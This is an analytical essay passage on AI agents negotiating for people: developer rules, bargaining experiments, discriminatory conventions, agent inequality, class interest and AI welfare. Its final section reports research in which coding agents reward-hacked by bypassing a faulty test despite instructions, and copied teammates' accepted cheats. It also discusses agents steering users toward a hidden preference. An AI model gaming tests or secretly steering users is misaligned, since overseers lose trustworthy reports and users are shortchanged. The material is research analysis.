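AI developers publish rules for what a model should do when its principals disagree. OpenAI's rules are in its Model Spec, a public document it revised in October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. By "developers", OpenAI means the businesses that build on its models, like the operator of Chloe's app. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found this chain of command fundamentally unchanged from the previous edition.

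OpenAI has also explained why it wants a chain of command. The company's goal is to benefit humanity, but it does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously, because OpenAI would then be settling moral questions for everyone. It wants them to follow applicable instructions from OpenAI, operators and users. This design aim is close to the reduction's first premise. If OpenAI succeeds, whatever its models do in a deal should trace back to someone's instructions.

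In Chloe's case, an operator's instruction to put the partner's lock first would outrank her request for a good price unless the instruction broke one of OpenAI's rules, which it might. By default, the model should approach questions objectively, and OpenAI described an earlier edition as discouraging models from steering users with an agenda. Newsroom America notes that operators and users can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but this probably doesn't cover a hidden preference for one shop, since honesty and transparency are among the Spec's five core values.

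The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 lists the same three kinds of principal. Claude should generally trust Anthropic most, then operators, then users, but the order is not strict. Operators can restrict what Claude does for users, but they cannot turn it against users' basic interests. These rules would probably allow an app to sell locks from only one shop if it did so openly, but they probably wouldn't allow it to secretly steer Chloe away from a cheaper lock.

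Ben isn't a principal under either company's rules. Anthropic asks Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation without representing that party's interests. OpenAI's value of "care" includes attention to the circumstances of people the model affects. So Ben can expect Ana's agent to be honest with him, but he can't expect a low price.

These rankings determine whose instructions win, not whose interests the agent serves. A user gets the whole gain from an ordinary deal despite ranking last, as Ana did when her agent sold Ben the bicycle, while the top-ranked developer usually earns nothing from the price. But developers have their own interests. The stated goals in the October edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) included protecting the company from legal and reputational harm. A developer with that goal might make its agents softer bargainers than users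 would like, to avoid complaints.

Published rules are more useful as evidence about the control condition. If a developer publicly forbids a bias and its agent shows it anyway, the rule is some reason to think the developer didn't choose the bias. Violations are to be expected, since OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). But a rule against steering would be weak evidence if the company also had a contract that paid it for steering.

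The Spec is also relevant to one part of the control condition, whether a principal would keep a bias if told of it. Mowshowitz quotes a passage in which OpenAI tells the model to consider how a user might respond to relevant information, but not to treat its prediction as a decision the user has already made. Suppose Ana's agent guesses that she wouldn't mind charging humans more. If the guess is right, the bias meets the control condition. But under the Spec, even a correct guess isn't Ana's decision, and the agent would do better to raise the matter with her.

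### Rules for agents that negotiate

How hard an agent should push for its user is a separate question, which Anthropic reportedly discussed with law firms. According to Colliander (2026), in *AI ska förhandla din lön* on the Swedish business site Realtid, the company wanted to know how lawyers advance a client's case while respecting a reasonable outcome. Anthropic declined to comment to the Financial Times, so the account relies on unnamed people familiar with the company's thinking.

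One of them said that Anthropic had explored having users sign a document confirming the agent's task and rules, like a power of attorney. The company was also considering how often an agent should check with its user during a negotiation. 凤凰网, the Chinese news site, also reports that Anthropic was studying norms for negotiations between models.

A signed mandate would make the control condition easier to check. If Ana signed a document allowing her agent to charge humans more, we could fairly call the bias hers. If she only authorized the agent to get the best price it could, we would still have to guess whether she would approve of the method. And if the permission were buried deep in the document, her signature would be weak evidence that she approved of it.

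Anthropic's rules can also move gains from one user to another. In its book-trading experiment with 201 employees, the company told half of the agents to be ruthless and the other half to also make sure that everyone got a book they liked. Colliander reports that the ruthless agents did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. 凤凰网 reports that some of the cooperative agents knowingly accepted books their users had ranked lower so that every agent could get one. Those users lost out because of an instruction Anthropic had written, but the benefit went to other employees, not to the company.

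Moving an agent from Haiku, Anthropic's cheapest model, to Opus improved results six times as much as telling it to be ruthless did. Michelle Vaccaro, whose large study of negotiating agents came up earlier, told the Financial Times that strong models could give bargaining skill to people who had never been able to afford a representative. But she warned that gaps in bargaining power could grow if the strongest agents go mainly to people with the most resources. This would be a conflict between richer and poorer people, as the reduction predicts.

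Anthropic's researchers compare AI agents with human professionals who have duties to their clients. A stockbroker in the United States, for example, must seek the best available price, and brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. The researchers suggest that AI agents may need similar certification, plus a test of whether an agent has understood its client. A best-price duty would have protected Chloe, whose agent chose a $48 lock when a $40 one was available, but not Ben, because Ana's agent was getting the best price it could for Ana.

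### When a company could have prevented the bias

If neither the user nor the operator gained from a bias, the developer may be to blame, since it could often have tested for the bias and removed it. That does not mean the developer wanted the bias or gained from it.

Anthropic ran its first market in four parallel versions, two with only Opus agents and two with a mix of Opus and Haiku. The technology site The Decoder stresses that the people with the weaker Haiku agents did not know they were losing out. Anthropic could have prevented this by using Opus throughout, but it chose the mixture because it wanted to compare the models. In the mixed markets, employees with Opus agents got the better prices. The price gap still set some people's interests against others', but Anthropic, whose choice of models created the gap, was not on the side that gained from it.

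Suppose now that Ana's agent is tough on humans because of something in its training data. She pays the developer a flat $20 a month, whatever price she gets for her bicycles. Ana gets the extra money if Ben pays the higher price. If he walks away, she loses the sale, and the developer may lose her as a customer. Either way, the developer could have prevented the bias and gained nothing from it.

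The developer might discover the bias and leave it in place because retraining the model is expensive. We could then say that it had decided to keep the bias, and Ben would have good reason to be angry with it. But the benefit condition still fails, because the developer's income would have been the same if the agent had ignored the label. The savings came from skipping the retraining rather than from charging Ben more. Similarly, a landlord who puts off fixing a boiler saves money and may owe the tenants compensation, but does not benefit from their being cold.

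Some facts would change this verdict. The developer would have a stake in the bias if it took a percentage of each sale, or if it attracted more sellers by advertising that its agents get higher prices from people who bargain for themselves. Internal messages about keeping the bias, or a refusal to remove it when the fix was easy, would be evidence that the developer chose to keep it. An investigator can look for all of this evidence, and it is more informative than knowing that the developer built the model.

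People built every AI system, and they could nearly always have built it differently. If that were enough to reduce AI bias to a conflict among people, every bias would count as such a conflict, including one that left every human worse off and one in an agent that nobody owned. The reduction would then be true whatever happened, and Ben could no longer learn from it who had gained at his expense.

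## Faithful agents and people who bargain for themselves

Suppose Ana's agent serves her faithfully. It charges Ben $20 more than it charges Chloe's agent because people who haggle for themselves usually agree to pay more, and Ana is happy with that. She gains from the bias, would keep it, and ends up with the money, so all three conditions hold. Ben's conflict is with Ana, so the discrimination does reduce to a conflict between human principals.

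It isn't very reassuring, though. Ben can learn from it who gained at his expense, but not how much people like him lose in total, whether the same people lose every time, or whether they can do anything about their losses. Perfectly faithful agents can sustain a convention that moves a lot of money from people who bargain for themselves to people who don't, and in some circumstances the convention leaves everyone worse off.

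### Who gains from the convention

In a hypothetical market, every deal divides 100 points between two people. Two agents split the points 50/50, and so do two direct bargainers. When an agent meets a direct bargainer, the agent's principal gets 70 and the direct bargainer gets 30.

Let p be the share of counterparts who use agents. Someone who delegates a deal meets another agent with probability p and a direct bargainer otherwise, so they average

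50p + 70(1 − p) = 70 − 20p.

Someone who deals directly averages

30p + 50(1 − p) = 50 − 20p.

Delegating is therefore worth 20 points a deal, whether almost everyone does it or almost no one.

| Share of counterparts with agents | Average when delegating | Average when dealing directly |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68 | 48 |
| 50% | 60 | 40 |
| 90% | 52 | 32 |

Both averages fall as agents spread. Delegators find fewer direct bargainers to take 70 from, and direct bargainers run into more agents.

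Most people would probably delegate some deals and handle others themselves. Someone who delegates a share d of their deals averages

d(70 − 20p) + (1 − d)(50 − 20p) = 50 − 20p + 20d.

If people meet at random, p is the average of everyone's d. So if everyone delegates equally often, d equals p and everyone averages 50. For example, when everyone delegates half their deals, Ben averages 60 with an agent and 40 without one, so his overall average is 50, the same as if agents ignored the label. Nobody gains from the convention, although agents still treat direct bargainers worse in every deal.

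If people delegate at different rates, someone who delegates in a share d of their deals gains 20(d − p) points a deal over an even split, where p is the average share. Anyone who delegates less than average therefore loses. Suppose half the people always delegate and the other half never do. Those who delegate average 60 points a deal and the others average 40. The overall average is still 50, because every deal splits 100 points between two people. No points go to an AI system, as the reduction predicts.

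A person who has a biased agent can still lose from the convention. Suppose Ana delegates only 30% of her deals in a market where p is 50%. She averages 50 − 10 + 6 = 46. Her agent's bias gains her 20 points whenever it meets a direct bargainer, but the convention lowers her average by 4 points a deal because she is more often the one without an agent. Making her own agent fair would leave her worse off, because she would give up those 20 points while other people's agents would still take 70 when she bargained directly.

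Random meetings are a poor model of shopping, where companies would probably delegate nearly everything. If every shop uses an agent and customers deal only with shops, a customer who delegates a share d of their purchases averages

50d + 30(1 − d) = 30 + 20d.

Customers now get between 30 and 50, never 70. Even if they all delegate equally often, they lose to the shops' owners unless they delegate every purchase.

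### Failed deals and fees

So far we have assumed that every deal goes through, but some people would rather walk away than accept 30, and others will misjudge how far they can push. Suppose everyone delegates equally often, and a share f of negotiations between an agent and a direct bargainer fail, leaving both sides with nothing.

The chance that a deal pairs an agent with a direct bargainer is 2p(1 − p). A failure destroys 100 points, or 50 for each side on average. Everyone therefore averages

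50 − 2p(1 − p) × f × 50 = 50 − 100fp(1 − p).

If p is 50% and one in ten of these deals fails, everyone averages 47.5. They would all be better off if agents split evenly with direct bargainers and no deals failed.

But no single principal has a reason to stop. An agent that asks a direct bargainer for 70 averages 0.9 × 70 = 63, and it would get only 50 by offering an even split. As with the bicycle, the bias stops benefiting the principal only when more than 2/7 of these deals fail. Sourbut and colleagues proved that perfectly faithful agents can fall into this kind of trap.

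The reduction still describes each deal correctly, since one person gets 70 and another gets 30. But it describes the market badly, because over a year of trading everyone loses and has the same interest in ending the convention.

Fees can have a similar effect. Since delegating is worth 20 points a deal, a company with no competitors could charge almost that much for an agent. If everyone delegated at a fee of 15, each person would keep 35, down from the 50 they got before anyone had an agent. They would still pay, because anyone who gave up their agent would get only 30.

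The fees go to the company's owners, so this is still a conflict among people. But the owners profit from a convention they may have done nothing to create, without taking part in any of the deals. Competition between developers would push fees down, and part of any fee would pay for the time agents save people.

### Why a faithful agent would look at the label

A faithful agent can charge humans more just because it expects them to behave differently, even if it doesn't dislike them. Economists call this *statistical discrimination*, which means using a group label to predict how an individual will act.

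Suppose every counterpart would accept an even split of 100, but only some give in when an agent asks for 70. The rest refuse, and the deal fails. The agent gets more on average by asking for 70 only when more than 5/7 of counterparts, or about 71%, give in.

Now suppose that 80% of humans give in but only 60% of AI agents do. Asking for 70 brings in 56 on average from humans and 42 from AI agents, so a faithful agent asks humans for 70 and splits evenly with AI agents. Ana would earn less if her agent treated everyone the same.

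Small differences in behaviour can lead to large differences in treatment. If 72% of humans and 70% of AI agents gave in, Ana's agent would still ask only humans for 70. It would average 50.4 points per deal with them, a gain of 0.4 for Ana. The humans' average would fall from 50 to 0.72 × 30 = 21.6, a loss of 28.4.

The label also misrepresents individuals. Ben might be someone who never gives in, but at first Ana's agent can only treat him as an average human. It could correct this assumption from his replies in a long negotiation, but it may have little information besides the label in a quick one.

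An accurate prediction also doesn't show that the difference would exist without the convention. If people learn that agents won't go below 70, more of them will give in, and the agents' expectations will become more accurate. But by the same logic, agents would favour humans if AI counterparts gave in more easily. Which group a faithful agent should press harder therefore depends on how people and models actually bargain.

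### Do humans or models give in more easily?

Some evidence suggests that models are easier to take advantage of than people. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Everyone started with ten chips of each colour. Green chips were worth 50 cents each to everyone, while each player had private values between 10 cents and $1 for the other colours. Players took turns proposing swaps and could earn the increase in the value of their chips as a bonus.

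The researchers then gave the same starting positions to groups of AI players running on GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro, both released in 2024. In the version with three colours, the human groups achieved 59% of the greatest possible gain and the GPT-4o groups 62%. But people usually offered about as many chips as they asked for, while the models often offered more, sometimes five for one. The models were also more likely than people to propose swaps that would have left them worse off. Other models usually accepted these offers.

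A third kind of player, a statistical program written for this game, never proposed a swap that would cost it money. Other players often rejected its proposals, but its groups still achieved 74–80% of the possible gain across the versions of the game. Qian and colleagues suggest that people might rationally become more aggressive once they realise they are dealing with a model that concedes. A faithful agent could draw the same conclusion and press AI counterparts harder.

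People and models never played each other in this study, but they did in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026). Its 78 participants, recruited at the University of Osaka, divided 100 points over ten rounds with either another person or GPT-5.4. The first player made an offer. If the second player rejected it, they made a counteroffer, and if that was rejected too, the first player made a final offer. Each rejection cut the value of the points to 60% of its previous level for the first player and 40% for the second.

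We can work out how purely selfish players would behave by starting from the last stage. There, the first player could keep all 100 points, which would be worth 36 after two delays. To get agreement one stage earlier, the second player would have to offer 60 points, also worth 36 to the first player after one delay. The second player would keep 40, worth 16 after that delay. So the first player needs to offer only 16 at the start.

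Hardly anyone offered so little. People's opening offers averaged 41.7 points to another person and 38.2 to GPT-5.4, so they pressed the AI harder, but by only 3.5 points. They proposed an even split in 27 of 130 openings to humans and 9 of 130 to the model.

Fu and colleagues also found that people accepted offers below 50 at nearly the same rate whether they came from humans (85.3%) or GPT-5.4 (86.0%). The model accepted 82.9% of the low offers it received from people, slightly less than the human rate. But the offers weren't identical, so the comparison gives little reason to press either group harder.

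The counteroffers made after a rejection give a clearer reason to bargain hard with the model. When GPT-5.4 turned down a human's opening offer, it offered the human an average of 58 points, whereas people who turned down GPT-5.4's offer offered it about 19. Asking for too much therefore risked less against the model than against a person, although these averages come from only 20 and 18 cases.

The most important result for the reduction comes from a third group, who also played GPT-5.4. The researchers told them that their own pay might depend on an AI agent's earnings, so they could infer that their opponent's points might go to another participant. Acceptance of the model's low offers rose from 86.0% to 97.6%.

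Nearly all of those offers gave the human 40 points and left 60 for the model. At an acceptance rate of 86.0%, such an offer earns the model an average of about 51.6 points from immediate agreements, barely more than the 50 it would get from an even split that everyone accepts. At 97.6%, the average is about 58.6. So driving a harder bargain with humans may earn more when they believe another person will get the money, as a faithful agent's counterpart has good reason to believe. Ben might be more willing to pay $170 because he knows it goes to Ana.

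I am cautious about extending this to bicycles, because a student might be kinder to a fellow participant in a laboratory than to a stranger who is charging too much. The change also seems to have affected only responses, since people's opening offers to the model barely moved, from 38.2 to 38.3. GPT-5.4 never bargained with another AI in this experiment, so we can't tell whether it would have treated an AI differently from a human.

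Other studies contradict the idea that models are generally soft negotiators. *LLM Rationalis?* compared people with four leading models and found that the models held extreme positions regardless of their leverage, while people adapted to the situation. *PieArena* (2026) found that the best language agents negotiated about as well as MBA students in business-school cases. If agents become tougher than most people, a faithful agent that relies on the counterpart's label will press humans harder.

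For now, the evidence doesn't support one rule for all humans and another for all AI counterparts. Models differ so much that a faithful agent would often learn more from knowing which model it faces than from knowing only that it faces an AI.

### Better and worse agents

The example assumed that two agents always split evenly. In experiments, the better agent often gets more, so people with good agents have an advantage over people with bad agents as well as people with none.

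In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had AI agents negotiate over real products, including electronics, vehicles and homes. The seller's agent knew the wholesale cost and the buyer's agent had a budget. In the baseline, both sides used DeepSeek-R1, one of the stronger models. The researchers then replaced it on one side with GPT-3.5 or one of two small Qwen models. Across the 39 negotiations that every pairing completed, buyers with weaker agents paid about 1% to 2% more than in the baseline, while sellers with weaker agents received 7% to 14% less.

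Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes the sellers' loss as up to 14% of profit, but the paper's figures compare the prices buyers paid. The loss of profit could be much larger. A seller who gets $86 instead of $100 for something that cost $80 loses 14% of the price and 70% of the profit. The paper's averages also combine cheap products with homes. The average baseline payment was above $1.4 million, so the most expensive items largely determine the result.

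A larger set of negotiations shows how agents divide the gains. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran a tournament at Yale among five models. Each model played both buyer and seller against all five, including itself, over the same 600 listings, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. In two-thirds of them, a deal could benefit both sides.

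The table divides the gains from completed deals into 100 points, as in the bicycle example.

| Buyer's model | Seller's model | Buyer's share | Seller's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | DeepSeek-V3 | 61.8 | 38.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3 | 48.5 | 51.5 |
| o3 | o3 | 32.3 | 67.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | o3 | 11.6 | 88.4 |

As a seller, OpenAI's o3 got 88.4 from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash but 67.7 from another copy of itself. The gap of about 21 points is slightly larger than the one in the convention and arose without any label for humans. Even two copies of o3 split the gains roughly 70/30, partly because the seller named the first price.

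As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded faster than any other model, giving up about two-thirds of its remaining room to concede in an average round. It got the smallest share of the gains, and conceding quickly didn't even help it reach agreement. It completed 86.4% of the deals that were possible, the lowest rate of any model, compared with 98.0% for o3. These figures suggest that a failure rate of one in ten is plausible, although they come from negotiations between agents.

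A few sellers even lost money. GPT-4.1 accepted a price below its minimum in 11.5% of its negotiations with o3 where no mutually beneficial deal existed. Newer models have since overtaken those that Bergemann and colleagues used. But a seller's advantage depends on how much better one agent is than the other, and that gap can remain when both improve.

People may not notice that their agent is the weaker one, and if they don't, they are unlikely to switch to a better one. In Anthropic's first market, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. Yet participants rated the two models' deals almost equally fair, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a seven-point scale. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku.

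The instructions that people write may matter too, although Anthropic found little effect. Qian and colleagues describe an experiment by Imas and colleagues in which people wrote prompts for agents that negotiated for them. Results varied more between these agents than between people who negotiated in person. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) found in a competition where entrants wrote the prompts that principles from the theory of human negotiation still mattered when both sides were AI agents. This suggests that people who know those principles can write better instructions.

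### Would wider access solve the problem?

Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, argue that unequal access to agents could become a new source of unequal power. They say access can differ in whether someone can use an agent at all, how good the agent is, and how many they can run at once. Running many agents could help Chloe even if hers were no better than anyone else's, because she could send ten of them to ten sellers and buy from whichever seller gave in first.

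In their view, agents differ from earlier technologies because running many of them is more like directing a workforce than using a better tool, and because they compete directly with one another. A faster computer might help someone prepare for a negotiation, but an agent can do the negotiating.

One could reply that these problems of access are temporary. Agents may become cheap, as many technologies have, and then everyone will have one. Sharp and colleagues themselves think a basic version may be good enough for many tasks. They also point out that widely available agents could reduce existing inequality by comparing prices, spotting deceptive offers and doing work that used to require expensive experts.

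In the example, the reply is right about what happens once everyone delegates every deal. Then p and d both equal 1, everyone averages 50, and the convention harms no one. But the reply is wrong about the period when agents are still spreading. When 10% of people have agents and the other 90% never use one, each person without an agent loses 2 points a deal compared with an even split. When 90% have agents, each person without one loses 18. The total transferred is the same in both cases, but in the second, far fewer people bear the loss.

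The last people without agents are unlikely to be a random group. Sharp and colleagues note that people may be unable to use an available agent because of cost, language or limited digital skills. Others will choose not to use agents for ethical or practical reasons. These people could avoid the loss by delegating, but they would have to give up something they value.

Wider access works better when customers deal only with shops that already use agents. A customer who starts delegating moves from 30 to 50, and those who don't delegate still get 30. Wider access also looks better if we don't assume that people got even splits before agents arrived. Ben may always have done badly against professional sellers, in which case an agent could give him his first fair deal. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) treats it as an open question whether inequality between agents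 is more troubling than existing kinds, and adds that agents could greatly reduce the power that online platforms have over their users.

Giving everyone an agent doesn't give everyone an equally good one, however. Suppose everyone has at least a basic agent, and premium agents take 60/40 from basic ones, while agents of the same kind split evenly. If a share r of counterparts have premium agents, a premium agent averages

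50r + 60(1 − r) = 60 − 10r,

and a basic one averages

40r + 50(1 − r) = 50 − 10r.

The gap has shrunk from 20 points to 10, but people who can afford better agents still gain at the expense of people who can't. Wider access to premium agents would still leave the remaining basic users worse off.

Sharp and colleagues discuss one proposal, *universal basic agency*, that would allow some of this gap to remain. Its premise is that justice requires everyone to have access to an agent, because an agent is useful whatever a person wants from life. Each person's agent would need to be good enough to be useful, even if others have better agents or more of them. A government could supply the agents itself or subsidise private ones. But relying on a single provider could weaken competition and leave people dependent on it.

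Another remedy in the literature on the agentic web is to verify agents' abilities and let them deal only with agents of similar ability. Gemini 2.5 Flash would then never have bargained with o3. People who bargain for themselves could similarly deal only with each other, which would bring Ben back to 50 points a deal. But if 90% of people used agents, he would have to approach ten people on average to find one who didn't.

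A rule that agents must offer humans and AI counterparts the same terms would help Ben without requiring him to get an agent. It would be hard to enforce, since an agent could guess from someone's typing speed that they were human. In a market where people meet at random, the rule would hurt those who delegate more than average and help those who delegate less, including some who own biased agents. Ana, who delegates 30% of her deals while the average is 50%, should vote for it, even though she would lose by following it alone.

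## Whether discrimination needs a shared class interest

Ana and the other people who would gain from a rule against price gaps have never met, but they clearly have a common interest. According to the reduction, AI agents have no such interest. But "class interest" has at least three senses, and discrimination can arise without the most demanding of them. A defender of the reduction therefore can't conclude that the market contains no class discrimination, only many separate deals in which one person did better than another.

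### Solidarity, common benefit and common treatment

Members of a group have *solidarity* when they aim to benefit the group, as when workers strike for a wage that future workers will also receive. They have a *common benefit* when the same arrangement makes each of them better off, even if they don't know about one another. They receive *common treatment* when other people treat them the same way because of a label. A teacher who calls on pupils alphabetically gives common treatment to everyone whose name starts with W, even if none of them gains or loses from it.

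Karl Marx saw that people can have common interests before they have solidarity. In *The Poverty of Philosophy* (1847), he described factory workers as strangers who are divided by competition for jobs but all want higher wages. He called them a class "as against capital, but not yet for itself". They become a class for itself by combining, and eventually they value their association enough to give up part of their wages to maintain it. Later writers usually call the earlier stage a "class in itself". *Class in Itself and Class Against Capital* (1983) argues that Marx did not draw that contrast and that his own phrase gives politics a larger role in forming classes, but on either reading people can form a class before they act together.

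Marx did not use "class interest" consistently. In 1847 he wrote that workers' interests become class interests as they unite, which suggests that class interest depends on solidarity. Five years later, in *The Eighteenth Brumaire of Louis Bonaparte*, he compared French smallholding peasants to potatoes in a sack, because they lived alike but had little to do with one another. He thought they were too disconnected to assert "their class interest" for themselves, which implies that they already had one.

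Ben is in a similar position to the peasants. Everyone who bargains directly loses from the convention, but they meet agents one at a time and rarely learn what others paid. Benkler and Syed's *Reconstructing Class Analysis* treats class as an unequal relation between people, and warns that living under such a relation doesn't guarantee that people will understand it in any particular way. On that view, whether Ben belongs to a class depends on the relation between people who bargain directly and people with agents, regardless of what either group thinks about itself.

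A group can also have an aim that most of its members reject. List, in *Group agency and social ontology*, summarises a book he wrote with the philosopher Philip Pettit, which argues that social scientists often need to ascribe beliefs and aims to groups, although group agency has its foundations in individuals. Suppose a company will charge human buyers more only if doing so is both profitable and legal, and its three directors disagree:

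| | Profitable? | Legal? | Charge humans more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Director 1** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Director 2** | Yes | No | No |
| **Director 3** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

If the directors vote on each of the two reasons and follow the results, the company will charge humans more, although two of the three directors oppose it. The company can have this aim because it has a procedure for turning votes into decisions. A market of separately owned agents has no such procedure, so a convention of charging Ben more can exist there even though neither the agents nor the market decided on it.

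### How players can discriminate without solidarity

The players in the bargaining simulation formed classes by learning from their own experience, and they needed little solidarity to do so. A player's rule uses its opponent's tag but never its own. A dark player could therefore take 70 from light players for thousands of periods without any information about its own colour, so it can't be aiming at a gain for dark players.

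The arrangement lasts because each side's behaviour confirms the other's expectations. Axtell and colleagues stress that this can happen even if the expectations have no prior justification.

In this market, the dark players share a benefit, since each gets 20 points more from a light opponent than it would under an even split. The light players all receive the same treatment, which leaves them worse off. This discriminatory convention arises even though neither group has solidarity.

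A convention can therefore be harmful even without solidarity. A light player who gets 30 instead of 50 loses 20 points, whether the dark players conspired against it or learned from experience. But solidarity would make a convention harder to end. Agents that cared about other agents might turn down profitable deals with humans to keep prices high, or punish an agent that offered Ben an even split. The simulated players do neither, and a dark player lowers its demand as soon as enough of its light opponents refuse to give in.

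### Goals and welfare

The reduction's first premise is that an AI agent has no stakes of its own. A stake could be a *functional goal*, a state that steers what a system does, as the goal of winning steers a chess program. It could also be *welfare*, which *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) defines as what is good for a being for its own sake. A chess program has a functional goal, but few people would say that losing is bad for it.

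Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that some AI systems may have both desires and wellbeing. They focus on language agents, which combine a language model with written records of observations, goals and plans. In a simulated town called Smallville, one such agent started with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited every other resident and asked what they would like to do at the party. On most of the leading theories of desire, they argue, this agent wanted to hold a party. Many philosophers think that someone's life goes well to the extent that their desires are satisfied. If both views are right, a successful party was good for the agent, perhaps even if it felt nothing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call their arguments inconclusive but still give this possibility a significant probability.

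Veit, in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, replies that a being without feelings has no welfare, whatever goals it has. A plant can be more or less healthy, and health may be part of what makes a life go well, but we don't usually conclude that plants have welfare. Companies may also have goals without welfare. List (2016), in *What is it Like to be a Group Agent?*, notes that philosophers widely accept companies and courts as agents, and tentatively argues that they lack consciousness. If List and Veit are both right, a company can pursue higher prices without being better off itself, although its owners may be.

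Behaviour alone is unlikely to settle the dispute. A later paper, also called *AI Wellbeing*, found that language models consistently behave as though some experiences are good for them and others bad, and that they try to end the bad ones when they can. It does not claim that the models are conscious, so both sides could accept its results.

A defender of the reduction has to deny that the agent has welfare to show that Ben has no conflict of interest with the agent itself. If Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are right, even a faithful agent could have a stake in the sale. Suppose Ana's agent wants to get her the highest price it can. Selling for $170 instead of $150 then benefits the agent as well as Ana, and all agents with similar desires share a benefit from the convention. The first premise would be false, although the agents' interests would only duplicate those of their principals.

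A bias that came from habit might not benefit the agent. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider the view that satisfying a desire is good for us only if we are genuinely attracted to its object. They suggest that an agent might be genuinely attracted to an action only when it reasons from its basic goals to that action. On this account, if Ana's agent charged humans more because of a reflex from training, the higher price would not benefit the agent.

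Agents don't need welfare to sustain discrimination. The simulated players sustained it with only a rule for choosing the demand with the highest expected payoff. Denying that AI agents have welfare supports the reduction's claim that the winners are human, but it doesn't show that people like Ben get a fair share.

### Conventions that no principal requested

Language models can form conventions too. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 agents running on the same model play a naming game. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt included a description of its last five interactions, but no indication that it belonged to a larger group. No agent earned points for getting the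 whole group to agree.

Nevertheless, with each of the four models tested, whole groups settled on a single letter. Three of the models did so within 15 rounds. Groups also settled on some letters much more often than others. The researchers call this *collective bias*, meaning a preference for certain letters rather than a prejudice against people.

In a version with only two letters, Q and M, a fresh agent running on Meta's Llama 3.1 model chose M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss, yet groups of these agents favoured M. A difference between the letters appeared by the third interaction. Among agents that had failed to match twice, those that had tried M and then Q went back to M 84.8% of the time, while those that had tried Q and then M went back to Q only 45.1% of the time.

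The agents had no preference at the start, but they responded to the same experience differently depending on the letter. A similar bias in bargaining would be hard to detect. Ana's agent could offer the same price to one human buyer and one AI buyer in a test, but still treat them differently after a few deals.

But nobody loses when a group chooses M over Q, so the experiment doesn't show that language models would settle on an unequal division. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, came a little closer by using socially loaded words. They measured how four models responded to different histories, then used those responses to simulate groups of up to many thousands of agents. Llama agents initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". With "her" and "his", two models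 settled on "her" and the other two on "his", although individual agents started with nearly identical preferences.

Flint and colleagues also found that larger groups were more predictable. Above a certain size, which varied with the model and the words, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. In the class simulation, chance determined whether the light or the dark players lost, but if bargaining works like the word game, a large population of copies could disadvantage the same group every time. The developer's training of the model would then have determined which group lost, even if nobody at the company had considered the matter.

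Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, question whether such conventions are new. They argue that we can't distinguish them from *data leakage*, in which models reproduce what they learned from their training data. The researchers' *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) points out that groups do not always settle on the same convention, which is hard to explain by memorisation alone. This argument is weaker for large groups, which Flint and colleagues found to be predictable. But both explanations count against the control condition, because the principals did not choose the convention, whether their agents recalled it from training data or invented it.

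### How forbidden behaviour spreads

The agents in the letter game had no instructions about which letter to prefer. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows that agents can also pick up behaviour that their instructions forbid. *Reward hacking* means getting a passing score by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, which worked on programming problems with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions told agents not to bypass the tests or write code that recognised particular test inputs, and to report any task they couldn't complete.

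When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' earlier code. When the record included a cheat that the system had accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, but Vaid found the same effect in several others. But Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

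Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and nothing was labelled "accepted". One planted agent cheated in every round. When the honest agents stayed silent, cheating among the others rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Cheating occurred in 44% of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, compared with 2% of those with none.

Unlike the letter game, these experiments gave agents no points for matching their neighbours. Vaid considers two reasons why they did so anyway. An accepted cheat may look like permission, and in one experiment, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. A cheat also shows agents a method that works. When an AI reviewer assigned the labels, it rejected nearly every cheat, but 34% of the agents that saw a cheat still cheated.

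If sellers' agents could read one another's completed deals, a habit of pressing humans harder might spread in the same way, even among agents whose principals had told them to treat everyone alike. This is conjecture, because Vaid studied only programming. Human buyers can also walk away from bad offers, which might discourage agents from copying the habit.

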